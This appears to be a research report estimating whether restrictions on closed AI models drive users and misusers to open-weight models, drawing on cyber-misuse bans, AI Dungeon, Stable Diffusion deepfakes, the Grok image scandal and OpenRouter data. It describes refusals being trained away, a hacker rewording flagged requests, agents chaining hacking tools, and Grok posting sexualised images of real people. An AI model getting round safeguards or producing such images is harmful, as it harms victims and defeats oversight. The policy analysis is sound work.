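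Independent hosting companies can also filter and log requests, but they may block very little in practice. Saebo and colleagues reached the three open-weight models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosts. All ten of MiMo's refusals came from its host's content filter, all five of DeepSeek's came from the model itself, and GLM-5.3 had none. Host filters therefore stopped 10 of 3,870 requests, or about 0.3%. This suggests that *h*, the fraction of misuse that a host stops, is close to zero, at least when counting only immediate blocks. However, the researchers used only one host for each model, and a host that lets a request through may still ban the customer later. Hosts that keep good logs could ban customers much more often than the 0.3% implies.

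When an open-weight model runs on a private machine, the only safeguard left is its training to refuse certain requests. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training can undo this in any model, so protective techniques can at best make the refusals more laborious to remove. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 also warns that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove.

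Most people who want a model without refusals can download one of the thousands that others have already altered, which takes no more skill than downloading the original. Researchers have also found versions trained for malicious tasks. Nobody knows how many people use these models. The test results of 88.9% for Beam and 71.6% for GLM-5.2 apply to the models as their developers released them, but a private user can get a version that refuses far less. CAISI treats its own safeguard results as a minimum estimate of how easily someone could misuse the model.

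### What a provider gains by watching

Closed providers can also study the users they ban. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about what their owners had done. It matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

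Most of the observed activity was preparation. Of the 832 account holders, 560 used Claude to develop malware, and nearly two thirds used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Those 54 were among the most dangerous, averaging 56.4 out of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, against 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may account for part of the rise.

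Anthropic has used the findings to extend its automatic detection to the behaviour that distinguished high-risk accounts. It also contributed results to Verizon's annual report on data breaches and shares technical indicators with governments and other companies. A victim's security team can study the traces an intruder leaves on its network, but it can't see the weeks the intruder may have spent writing and disguising malware beforehand. Most of these attackers used AI to prepare, so an AI provider can see activity that few others can.

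The study also helps explain why Anthropic wanted to keep records of everything people did with Fable 5. Its most dangerous case was a group called GTG-1002, which ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. GTG-1002 used 30 of the catalogued techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to standard hacking tools so that the AI could carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. A filter that judges each request separately could easily miss this. With 30 days of stored traffic, Anthropic can also search past requests for a method it has only just learned to recognise. But in an operation that lasts several months, the earliest requests may be gone by the time anyone becomes suspicious.

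Critics can reply that providers often notice misuse too late, and the GTG-1002 case supports them. Guru and colleagues themselves report that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had presumably also broken into networks before Anthropic banned them. The median account in the study had used 16 different attack techniques. The hacker in Addis Ababa also reworded the few requests that were flagged and carried on.

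Filters that block individual requests can also act late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra produced a working proof of concept or exploit before the refusal came. Newer filters seem to act sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol processed an average of 26,533 tokens (words or pieces of words) before a refusal, while the later GPT-6.1 Sol processed only 262.

None of this gives a value for *m*, the fraction of misuse that monitoring would stop. Nobody knows how many malicious accounts Anthropic missed, and the study doesn't report how long each of the 832 banned accounts had been active. A late ban can still cut an attack short, so *m* is unlikely to be zero. The public cases probably make monitoring look less effective than it is, because an attacker whom Anthropic bans on the first day usually doesn't make the news, unlike one who breaks into a government.

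## What happened when early image and story generators were restricted and open ones were not?

Monitoring can also drive users away from a provider. In 2021 OpenAI pressed an early customer to control what players wrote in a game, and thousands of people showed interest in a rival built on an open-weight model. A year later OpenAI put an image generator behind a waitlist and content filters, and another company soon released a similar one that anyone could download.

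### AI Dungeon and NovelAI, 2021

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game from the startup Latitude. The player types what a character does, and a language model writes what happens next. The game launched in December 2019 on a model that OpenAI had released openly, and some players soon found it would write sexual scenes. In July 2020 Latitude added GPT-3, a much stronger model that OpenAI kept closed. OpenAI made most GPT-3 customers use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021).

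In the spring of 2021, a new monitoring system at OpenAI showed that some players were getting Latitude's game AI Dungeon to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's account, says the company could either write a filter in a hurry or adopt OpenAI's, which would have ruled out sex and fantasy violence altogether. Latitude wrote its own and turned it on on 26 April without telling players. The filter flagged phrases as harmless as "8-year-old laptop". The system also banned some players by mistake, and Latitude's staff began reviewing private stories. Some of the offending text had not come from players, because both Latitude's training data and OpenAI's underlying model contained such material.

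Players objected to the false alarms, but they seem to have been angrier about the idea of staff reading their private fiction. The game's rating in Google's app store, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Within days, a small group of developers had started NovelAI, which promised encrypted stories and no censorship. It planned to use GPT-Neo, an open-weight model from the volunteer group EleutherAI. A reporter for Utah Business saw NovelAI's chat server grow from zero to more than 6,000 members in a few days, before the service reached its first test version. Three months after it started, NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 subscribers, according to CoreWeave, which supplied its computing power and published the figures as advertising.

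Nobody seems to have counted how many of these people came from AI Dungeon. Many evidently did, since NovelAI let newcomers load and continue their old stories. But people could join a chat server and still play AI Dungeon, and a registered account may belong to someone who tried the service once. According to OpenAI's website, AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day at the time. Dividing NovelAI's 40,000 accounts by that number wouldn't show what share of players left, because the accounts include everyone who ever signed up, not just daily users.

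Even less is known about how many of the people who left wanted the content OpenAI had set out to stop. Latitude still allowed sexual content between adults. One player downloaded several hundred thousand stories through a security flaw and found sexually explicit words in 31% of a sample of 188,000, but that figure covers explicit stories of every kind. Most of the people who left may not have been writing anything the new rule prohibited.

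People who used GPT-Neo to write stories for pleasure accepted a considerably worse model than GPT-3. A comparison posted on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo*, notes that the largest GPT-3 had about 65 times as many parameters and comfortably beat GPT-Neo on every benchmark. For them, privacy and freedom could evidently make up for a large loss of quality.

Latitude itself also moved away from OpenAI. In August 2021 it stopped reviewing stories by hand and announced that it would send requests that triggered OpenAI's filter to Latitude's own models, according to an update quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. It later changed its main AI supplier. It now says that it encrypts stories and that no human moderates unpublished ones. Critics of restriction could cite this as stronger evidence than NovelAI's 6,000 chat members, because a business customer that changes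 supplier takes all its users with it. OpenAI could no longer see much of the game's traffic, but Latitude kept the ban on sexual content involving children that OpenAI had insisted on.

NovelAI gained customers because of the filter, but the demand and the open model already existed. Players had been writing sexual scenes for sixteen months, and EleutherAI had kept GPT-Neo in storage for months before releasing it on 21 March, five weeks before Latitude switched the filter on. OpenAI's decisions did contribute indirectly to the supply, because EleutherAI had set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3 after OpenAI kept that model closed.

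### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, 2022

OpenAI first gave access to DALL-E 2, its text-to-image generator, to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users in the spring of 2022. By 18 May, these users and a few who joined later had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI was about to start admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). On 20 July it began inviting a million more. Users got a small free allowance each month and could buy 115 further requests for $15, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022).

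The startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August 2022. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, described it as similar to DALL-E, with the crucial difference that the company had released "the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home. Shortly before the public release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model also lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from making images of public figures or content that OpenAI considered too toxic.

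Some people who chose Stable Diffusion that autumn may have wanted pictures that OpenAI refused to make, but others may have been tired of waiting, short of money or keen to tinker with the model. Even an accurate count of its users would therefore overstate how many people OpenAI's content rules had driven away.

DALL-E's use doubled in late 2022 while a free and less filtered competitor was available. When OpenAI dropped the waitlist in September, more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E to make over 2 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). By 3 November, more than 3 million people were making 4 million images a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Some growth was to be expected because OpenAI had just opened access to everyone, and many users could have left without it showing in the totals.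 OpenAI may also have ended the waitlist sooner because of the competition.

Stable Diffusion was still widely used more than two years after its release, long after DALL-E 2's waitlist had ended. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that the model's two most popular versions together had 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. This isn't a count of users, because one person or automated system can download the same file many times.

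### Sexual images of real people and of children

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute looked for models that people had altered to produce deepfakes, realistic fake images of an identifiable person. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that adjust a large image model without retraining all of it. Making one takes as few as 20 pictures of the person and a good consumer graphics card.

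Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times. The first appeared in November 2022, the month the site launched and three months after the release of Stable Diffusion. In December 2024 alone, users uploaded almost 2,400 such models. Of about 2,000 deepfake models that the researchers examined closely, 96% imitated women. The targets included film stars, musicians and at least one Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

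These figures count tools, and the researchers could not see what people made with them. Only 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude". The tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibits sexual images of real people and uploaders had good reason to be discreet. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, so a ban on making them with services like DALL-E could hardly have created the interest. Open release made the images much easier to produce and let people download models that others had made. One user had uploaded 975 of the models.

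Kapoor and colleagues had singled out this kind of misuse in 2024 as one where open models added considerable risk. The Oxford count gives a reason why the substitute can be better than the closed model for a harmful purpose. Users could train Stable Diffusion, unlike DALL-E 2, to reproduce a particular neighbour or actress. This means that *a*, the relative harm of each attempt in the earlier formula, can be greater than 1.

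The same technique has produced sexual images of children. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a huge list of links to web images used to train Stable Diffusion, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Offenders have since trained their own add-ons on abuse images. Analysts from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and gets it removed, saw 202 models on offer on one dark web forum in December 2025, some of them imitating known victims. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that a typical AI image in 2023 showed a single motionless child. The first fully synthetic videos, in 2024, were jerky and easy to recognise, but realistic video was commonplace by 2025, according to the same report.

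The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. These counts partly reflect where analysts looked, as the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges. It also reports that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which suggests that the increase in videos came from supply. Offenders had wanted videos in 2024 too, and got convincing ones when they could download a model capable of making them.

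Most of these people probably wouldn't have used DALL-E even if OpenAI had let them. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, open-source models are offenders' "tool of choice" because they run privately and accept any prompt. Members of some dark web forums warn each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban people who try to use them. Members fear that the provider keeps records that could identify them.

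This group would have avoided a monitored service whatever its content rules, so those rules didn't drive them away. Their use of Stable Diffusion is strong evidence that open release can cause serious harm, but we can learn very little from it about whether restrictions push users to open models.

### The Grok image scandal, 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a real example of an unrestricted closed image generator. xAI also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women and children with requests that Grok undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

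In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children. In *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), AI Forensics separately analysed more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger.

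Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the Center extrapolated that figure from 101 examples and used a broader definition of a sexualised image that included swimwear and underwear. The IWF applies British criminal law, and as of 8 January it had found nothing from Grok on X that was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). It did find criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users boasted of making them with Grok Imagine (Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026)). So fear of being traced keeps many offenders away from closed services, but not all.

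By the time of the scandal, anyone with a suitable computer had been able to download an unfiltered image model for more than three years, yet Grok's output still rose fourteenfold in nine days. If the displacement argument were right and refusals simply sent people to open models, the users who turned to Grok would already have been making these pictures at home, and a permissive chatbot would have added little. Most of them had probably never installed an image model and weren't going to. For casual users, then, the diversion share *d* looks far below 1.

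Grok is a complicated case because it offered an audience as well as a tool, and some users may already have been making such images elsewhere. A user who wanted to humiliate a woman in front of her followers couldn't do that just by running Stable Diffusion. But this doesn't support the displacement argument, because an audience is another thing a blocked user would have had trouble finding on an open model.

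X then added its own restrictions. On 8 January it limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images dropped significantly. The following week it said that nobody could use Grok's X account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards, and that its separate app and website continued to make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the problem persisted. Some users may have moved from X to Grok's own app, where xAI could still have stopped them. The number who moved to open-weight models is unknown.

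An unrestricted DALL-E 2 would therefore probably have made things worse. It would have served casual users, as Grok did, while the most committed offenders would have kept using software that nobody could monitor. A closed provider can monitor use, but xAI could do so in January and millions of sexualised images still went out.

A better argument against OpenAI's caution is that DALL-E's waitlist and filters may have pushed harmless artists to Stable Diffusion, where they helped improve the open substitute for everyone. Only 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined imitated real people, and fewer still advertised sexual content. Most of the community was making other things, but its tutorials, add-ons and sharing sites also helped the minority making deepfakes. This could be a real drawback of restriction, but its size is hard to estimate because many hobbyists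 wanted to alter the model itself, and OpenAI could have satisfied them only by publishing the weights.

### Why images may be a poor guide to hacking and biology

The two early cases are still the clearest examples of people turning to an open model for work that a closed one refused, and people continue to use open-weight models for role-play. But the two cases are not a sound basis for estimating what share of people seeking help with cyberattacks or biological weapons would switch to open models.

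The Internet Watch Foundation cites an estimate that open-source models are several months behind commercial ones, but that lag does little to protect people whose faces appear in the images, because a slightly worse picture does nearly as much harm. A lag matters more for cyberattacks, because an exploit that almost works doesn't get the attacker in, and any delay gives defenders time to repair the flaw.

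Stable Diffusion also ran on a home computer from its first week, which the largest open-weight language models of 2026 can't do.

Someone making a deepfake needs no help, has no defences to get past, and can post the finished picture in seconds. Someone with a model's instructions for growing a pathogen still has to find the materials, a laboratory and the practical skill to use them. A hacker has to break into a system whose owner may be monitoring it.

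## Why do users choose open-weight models, and how much of it is about restrictions?

The best public record of developers moving between closed and open-weight language models comes from OpenRouter, an online marketplace. A developer's program sends OpenRouter a request that names a model, and OpenRouter passes the request to a company that runs that model. Switching from Claude to DeepSeek can be as simple as changing the name in the request. By 2026, OpenRouter offered more than 400 models.

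Open-weight models have gone from a minority of this traffic to a majority. Most of that growth is probably due more to price than to refusals, so it is weaker evidence for the displacement argument than it seems. Nobody has isolated either effect, however.

### Who uses OpenRouter

OpenRouter's customers aren't typical AI users. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, notes that the traffic comes disproportionately from apps for programming and for chatting with fictional characters. The traffic data also leaves out any use of ChatGPT's own app and of models that people run on their own machines.

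OpenRouter's customers are also unusually ready to switch models. In its anonymised account records from January 2024 to April 2026, the average account used more than five models, and 70% of accounts used models from at least two providers (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found much less variety among business customers of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In mid-2025, about half of those firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others sent more than 90% of their traffic to one model. This is partly because Azure offered a narrower choice of models, mostly OpenAI's. Still, an OpenRouter developer whose request is refused can try another company's model within a minute, while a firm on Azure may have no other model set up.

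Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's AI tokens in May 2026. It has millions of accounts, whereas OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 and Alphabet reported more than a billion monthly users of its Gemini app in October. If 1% of OpenAI's users (12 million people) left for open-weight models, OpenRouter's figures might not show it.

### From about 1% to more than half

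Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic in *State of AI*. Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. Open-weight models from other countries, such as Meta's Llama, averaged about 14%.

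Using data from OpenRouter's public pages, Demirer and colleagues found that the combined share of open-weight models peaked at 45% in August 2025 and fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to popular new closed models from xAI, especially one for coding.

Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that the Chinese share had passed 50% by the summer of 2026. Asplund dates the starting share of about 2% to mid-2025, but that must be too late, because Demirer and colleagues found that DeepSeek alone reached 20% around then. The 2% figure fits late 2024.

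*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimated how much of OpenRouter's traffic went to the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four companies (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
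| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The remaining 77% in July includes American open-weight models and smaller companies' closed models, so it is consistent with a Chinese share of somewhat over half. Nearly all of the fall in the four companies' share came in the first half of 2026, but use of their closed models almost tripled in those six months and grew nearly fortyfold over the whole period. Open-weight models gained share mainly because their use grew even faster.

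Taboga mentions Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. But we can't tell from a falling share how many other customers did the same.

Some published usage shares can mislead because they cover only the most popular models. The ten most-used models accounted for about 60% of all tokens in December 2025, so a company with half of those tokens might have had only 30% of the total.

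Open-weight models have a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that they had about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens but less than 5% of its revenue. Closed models cost about six times as much per token on average. If that price gap had stayed the same, open-weight models with half the tokens in 2026 would have received only about a seventh of the spending.

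Neither measure counts people. Borri and colleagues found that by April 2026, about half of OpenRouter's tokens came from requests in which a model used an outside tool, up from almost none in 2024. Programs that make these requests often send long files back and forth, so one company running coding agents can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting.

### Do new models take users from old ones?

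Fradkin tested this by tracking daily use around three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, but use of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, soon became more popular than every model Fradkin compared it with. None of those models lost noticeable traffic, so Gemini 2.0 Flash seems to have attracted new work.

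Demirer and colleagues found the same contrast across six releases on OpenRouter. Claude 3.7's gain in use almost exactly matched Claude 3.5's loss, while Google's cheap models added to total use. Cheap open-weight models may also be growing by taking on work that nobody would have paid Claude's prices for, and that growth would not displace Claude.

All six of those models were closed, so this is only an analogy. The method also assumes that nothing else important happened in the same weeks, but a large app joining OpenRouter could produce a jump by itself. And because the method compares totals, the graph would stay flat if a thousand users left Claude and a thousand others arrived.

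Nagle and Yue also found that many customers used a closed model even when an open-weight model was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They estimate that if all such customers had switched, the total saving across the market would have been about $24.8 billion in 2025. Customers' reasons for not switching might include the cost of switching, brand loyalty or distrust of foreign models, but the researchers couldn't separate these with their data.

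Customers' willingness to pass up savings this large is weak evidence that they would also put up with occasional refusals. A customer who ignores a discount still has a working model, while one whose request Claude blocks has to find another way to get the job done.

### Price

Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. The gap was still large in 2026. According to Taboga, running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $5,631 with Claude Fable 5, a closed model, and $712 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that scored somewhat lower. But xAI's Grok 4.5, which is also closed, cost $640, so a customer who only wanted to save money didn't have to switch to an open-weight model.

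Asplund attributes the 2026 growth in open-weight use to developers who moved their easier tasks from expensive frontier models to cheaper open-weight ones. A fall of about 60% in OpenRouter's revenue per token supports this explanation, as does the timing. The surge began in March, three months before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its unusually strict filters, so those filters can't have started it. However, earlier closed models also refused some requests, and Asplund doesn't measure how much those refusals contributed.

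Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* presents a theoretical model that predicts a similar split, in which customers who get little value from each request choose the cheap open-weight model and those who get a lot stay with the premium one.

The effect of price is hard to measure. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices, and found that when a host cut its price by 1%, its traffic rose by about 1.1%. Model quality can't explain the increase, because every host was running the same model. But the result only covers how customers choose between hosts of a model such as DeepSeek, and OpenRouter's software makes some of those choices for them. It doesn't measure how many Claude users would switch to DeepSeek if Claude became more expensive.

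Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models instead and found almost no relationship between price and use. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This probably understates the effect of price, because people often use expensive models for their better quality. Price is the best explanation for the shift to open-weight models, but nobody has a good estimate of how much of the shift it caused.

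### Role-play

Refusals probably matter most in role-play, where a user and a model make up a story together. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled in mid-to-late 2025. Programming came second, at 15% to 20%. Over the same period, closed models' share of all role-play fell from about 70% in May to 42%.

The researchers suggest that open-weight models are attractive for role-play because content filters restrict them less. That is plausible, given what happened with AI Dungeon, but it is their interpretation, since they never saw users' prompts or the models' responses. They worked from the totals of a Google classifier that OpenRouter had run on about 0.25% of prompts, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each.

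The classifier labelled 15.4% of role-play tokens as adult content. That figure covers both open-weight and closed models. If it holds for open-weight models alone, adult role-play was about 8% of their traffic. This is a very rough estimate of the share of open-weight use that closed models might have refused, because the classifier probably labelled some sexual stories as games, and closed models would have written some of the adult material.

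Role-players also have reason to care about price. Demirer and colleagues found that role-players mostly use models well below the frontier, so they give up little by choosing a cheap one. And many of them still use closed models. In Fradkin's data, the role-play app SillyTavern sent most of its traffic to DeepSeek and Claude.

Role-play is less important for the Chinese models that grew so much in 2026. It made up only about a third of their traffic in 2025, less than programming and technology combined.

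### What people say they want

Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run open-weight models on their own computers. They collected posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and then closely analysed 134 of the most discussed posts and 2,270 comments. They report the reasons members gave, but not how many members gave each one.

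No study ranks all the motives. Combining the forum with the marketplace data gives this rough order, in which the middle three could easily change places:

1. **Price.** It best fits the growth on OpenRouter. On the forum, one member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest online provider. Another worked out that a new Apple computer would have to run flat out for six years to pay for itself against OpenAI's prices.
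2. **Privacy.** Members didn't want to send personal data or private code to a company. One used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' information confidential. This can explain why people run models at home, but hardly why they use OpenRouter, where a hosting company still receives the request.
3. **Control.** People can retrain an open-weight model, experiment with it and use it offline.
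4. **Reliability.** One member complained that a provider had changed its model without warning and broken their work. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it.
5. **Fewer refusals.** Members compared a model with strict safety filters to "a dull knife that can't cut". They used uncensored models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things.

Fewer refusals would rank higher if this list covered only role-players, and perhaps if it covered only security researchers. It ranks last here because there is so little sign that refusals drive the choice of model in coding, which accounts for much of the traffic. The forum's members had also already chosen to run their own models, so they can't tell us why most people haven't. Many members found open-weight models hard to install and less capable than closed ones.

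Restrictions also affect some of the other motives. A company that leaves Anthropic over its 30-day storage rule would say it left for privacy, and one that worries about losing access overnight would cite reliability. Counting only the people who complain about refusals therefore understates how many users restrictions drive away.

### How much of the shift could refusals explain?

None of these researchers estimates how much restrictions contribute to users' choice of open-weight models, not even those who mention looser filters as a reason. Demirer and colleagues measured the effects of price and speed but not of refusals.

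If all four companies in Taboga's table had blocked 5% of their OpenRouter sessions in July 2026, which is more than Fable 5 rerouted at first, and every blocked session had moved to another model, roughly 0.7 trillion tokens a week would have moved. That is about 1.5% of the 45 trillion that went to models other than the four companies' closed ones.

So individual refusals can't account for much of the growth. They could account for more if a few refusals led a customer to move all of its work, including the 95% that was never refused. A company that uses AI for security testing might well do that, since it can't rely on a model that may stop halfway through a job.

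Restrictions can also cause switching that usage shares don't show. Someone who uses Claude all day and sends DeepSeek the one request Claude blocked barely changes either model's share. Many people could be doing this without affecting the published figures noticeably, especially on OpenRouter, where most customers already use several models.

### What data would settle it?

To isolate the effect of refusals, a researcher would have to change how often a model refuses while keeping its price and quality the same. Anthropic could make its filters slightly stricter for a random half of its customers and compare how much each half used Claude afterwards. But Anthropic would learn only whether customers had cut back, not what they used instead.

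OpenRouter is better placed, because the same account may use both closed and open-weight models. A researcher could look for cases where Claude blocked a request and the account sent a similar one to an open-weight model a few minutes later. The proportion of blocked requests followed by such a switch would be a direct estimate of *d*, the diversion share, for OpenRouter's customers.

Nobody seems to have published such a study. The records that Borri and colleagues used come closest, since they follow each account from day to day and across models. They include the number of requests, the tokens and the cost, but Borri and colleagues don't mention any record of refusals. A refusal written in words looks like any other answer unless someone reads it, and OpenRouter analyses the text only for customers who have agreed to that. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal experiment would give some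 randomly chosen users access to a model and withhold it from others, but they didn't have one.

Most of the open-weight models that gained users in 2026 were both cheaper than the leading closed models and less likely to refuse, so their growth doesn't show which of the two attracted users. Kimi K3 might have offered a natural test. It was only about 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests, so price would have been a weaker explanation for a rush of customers. However, Moonshot paused new subscriptions, which ruined the test. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was a more sudden change, but it doesn't isolate the effect of refusals because it removed the whole model, including for people who had never had a request refused.

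Even a perfect study of OpenRouter would mostly describe legitimate developers, so a few hundred attackers could all move to open-weight models without noticeably changing any of these percentages.

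## What do people do when their whole country is cut off?

OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A national cut-off blocks teachers as well as hackers, so it shows what ordinary people do when they can't legally use a leading closed model. Some use DeepSeek instead, others bypass the block and use ChatGPT anyway, and many seem to go without AI.

### DeepSeek's share in restricted countries

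Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that in late 2025 DeepSeek had a very high market share in several countries where American services face restrictions, and was little used in North America and Europe.

| Country | Working-age people using AI | DeepSeek's market share | Working-age people using DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | about 14.5% |
| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | about 4.7% |
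| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | about 3.0% |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | about 3.4% |

The last column multiplies the other two. It assumes that "market share" means share of AI users, which Microsoft doesn't specify. Outside China, DeepSeek has a large share of a small number of users. In the United States, 28.3% of working-age people used AI, so DeepSeek would need only about 12% of American users to reach as much of the population as it does in Russia.

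Microsoft doesn't explain how it calculated DeepSeek's shares. Its estimates of overall AI use come mainly from Windows computers, as Misra, Wang and colleagues explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025). They counted how many of the Windows users who share usage data with Microsoft visited any of a list of AI sites. They then scaled the result by how many people in the country have a computer, and added an estimate for phones. They warn that their data are limited for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China.

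The list of sites includes chatbots from Baidu and Alibaba but not Doubao, Kimi or Yuanbao, popular Chinese rivals to DeepSeek. If Microsoft used the same list to work out market shares, its 89% figure for China is probably too high. The Russian figure should be less affected, because the list includes the Russian assistants Alice and GigaChat.

If the shares come from website visits, they measure use of DeepSeek's own chatbot, which DeepSeek can still monitor, and leave out anyone who runs the downloaded weights privately.

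### Is the block the reason?

DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Microsoft thinks this helped it spread where people can't easily pay for a subscription. But it is also free in North America and Europe, where few people use it. Africa is a better test of how much price and promotion matter, because ChatGPT is available in most of the continent, incomes are low, and Huawei and other Chinese companies have promoted DeepSeek there. According to the technology site Cloud Wars, Microsoft's data showed DeepSeek with a share of 11% to 20% across large parts of Africa. If being free and promoted is enough to explain that share, it probably explains some, but not most, of DeepSeek's 43% share in Russia and 56% in Belarus.

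ChatGPT was unavailable in Eritrea but available in neighboring Ethiopia, so the two countries could have made a better comparison. But Misra and colleagues had too little data for either country and gave both the same East African average.

Chinese phones that come with DeepSeek installed are a less likely explanation for these figures. Microsoft mostly observes desktop computers, so a phone's default assistant would affect its data only indirectly, for example if people got used to DeepSeek on their phones and then opened it at work.

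Some rich countries have restricted DeepSeek itself, which may widen the contrast. Italy's data protection authority, for instance, ordered a block on the app in January 2025. But most Western governments let the public use it, and Microsoft says uptake was low in places such as Israel and South Korea because people already had products that suited them.

China is the hardest case to interpret because its government also restricts foreign chatbots, and DeepSeek is a domestic product that works well in Chinese. DeepSeek might dominate there even if OpenAI lifted its block.

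### How many people go without?

A comparison with Kazakhstan gives a rough idea of how many Russians the restrictions leave without AI. Kazakhstan's income per person is close to Russia's, many of its people speak Russian, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT there. According to Microsoft, 13.7% of working-age people in Kazakhstan used AI in late 2025, compared with 8.0% in Russia. If Russians would have used AI at the Kazakh rate without the restrictions, then about a quarter of those would-be users used DeepSeek, a third used something else, such as a Russian assistant or ChatGPT through a VPN, and around 40% used nothing.

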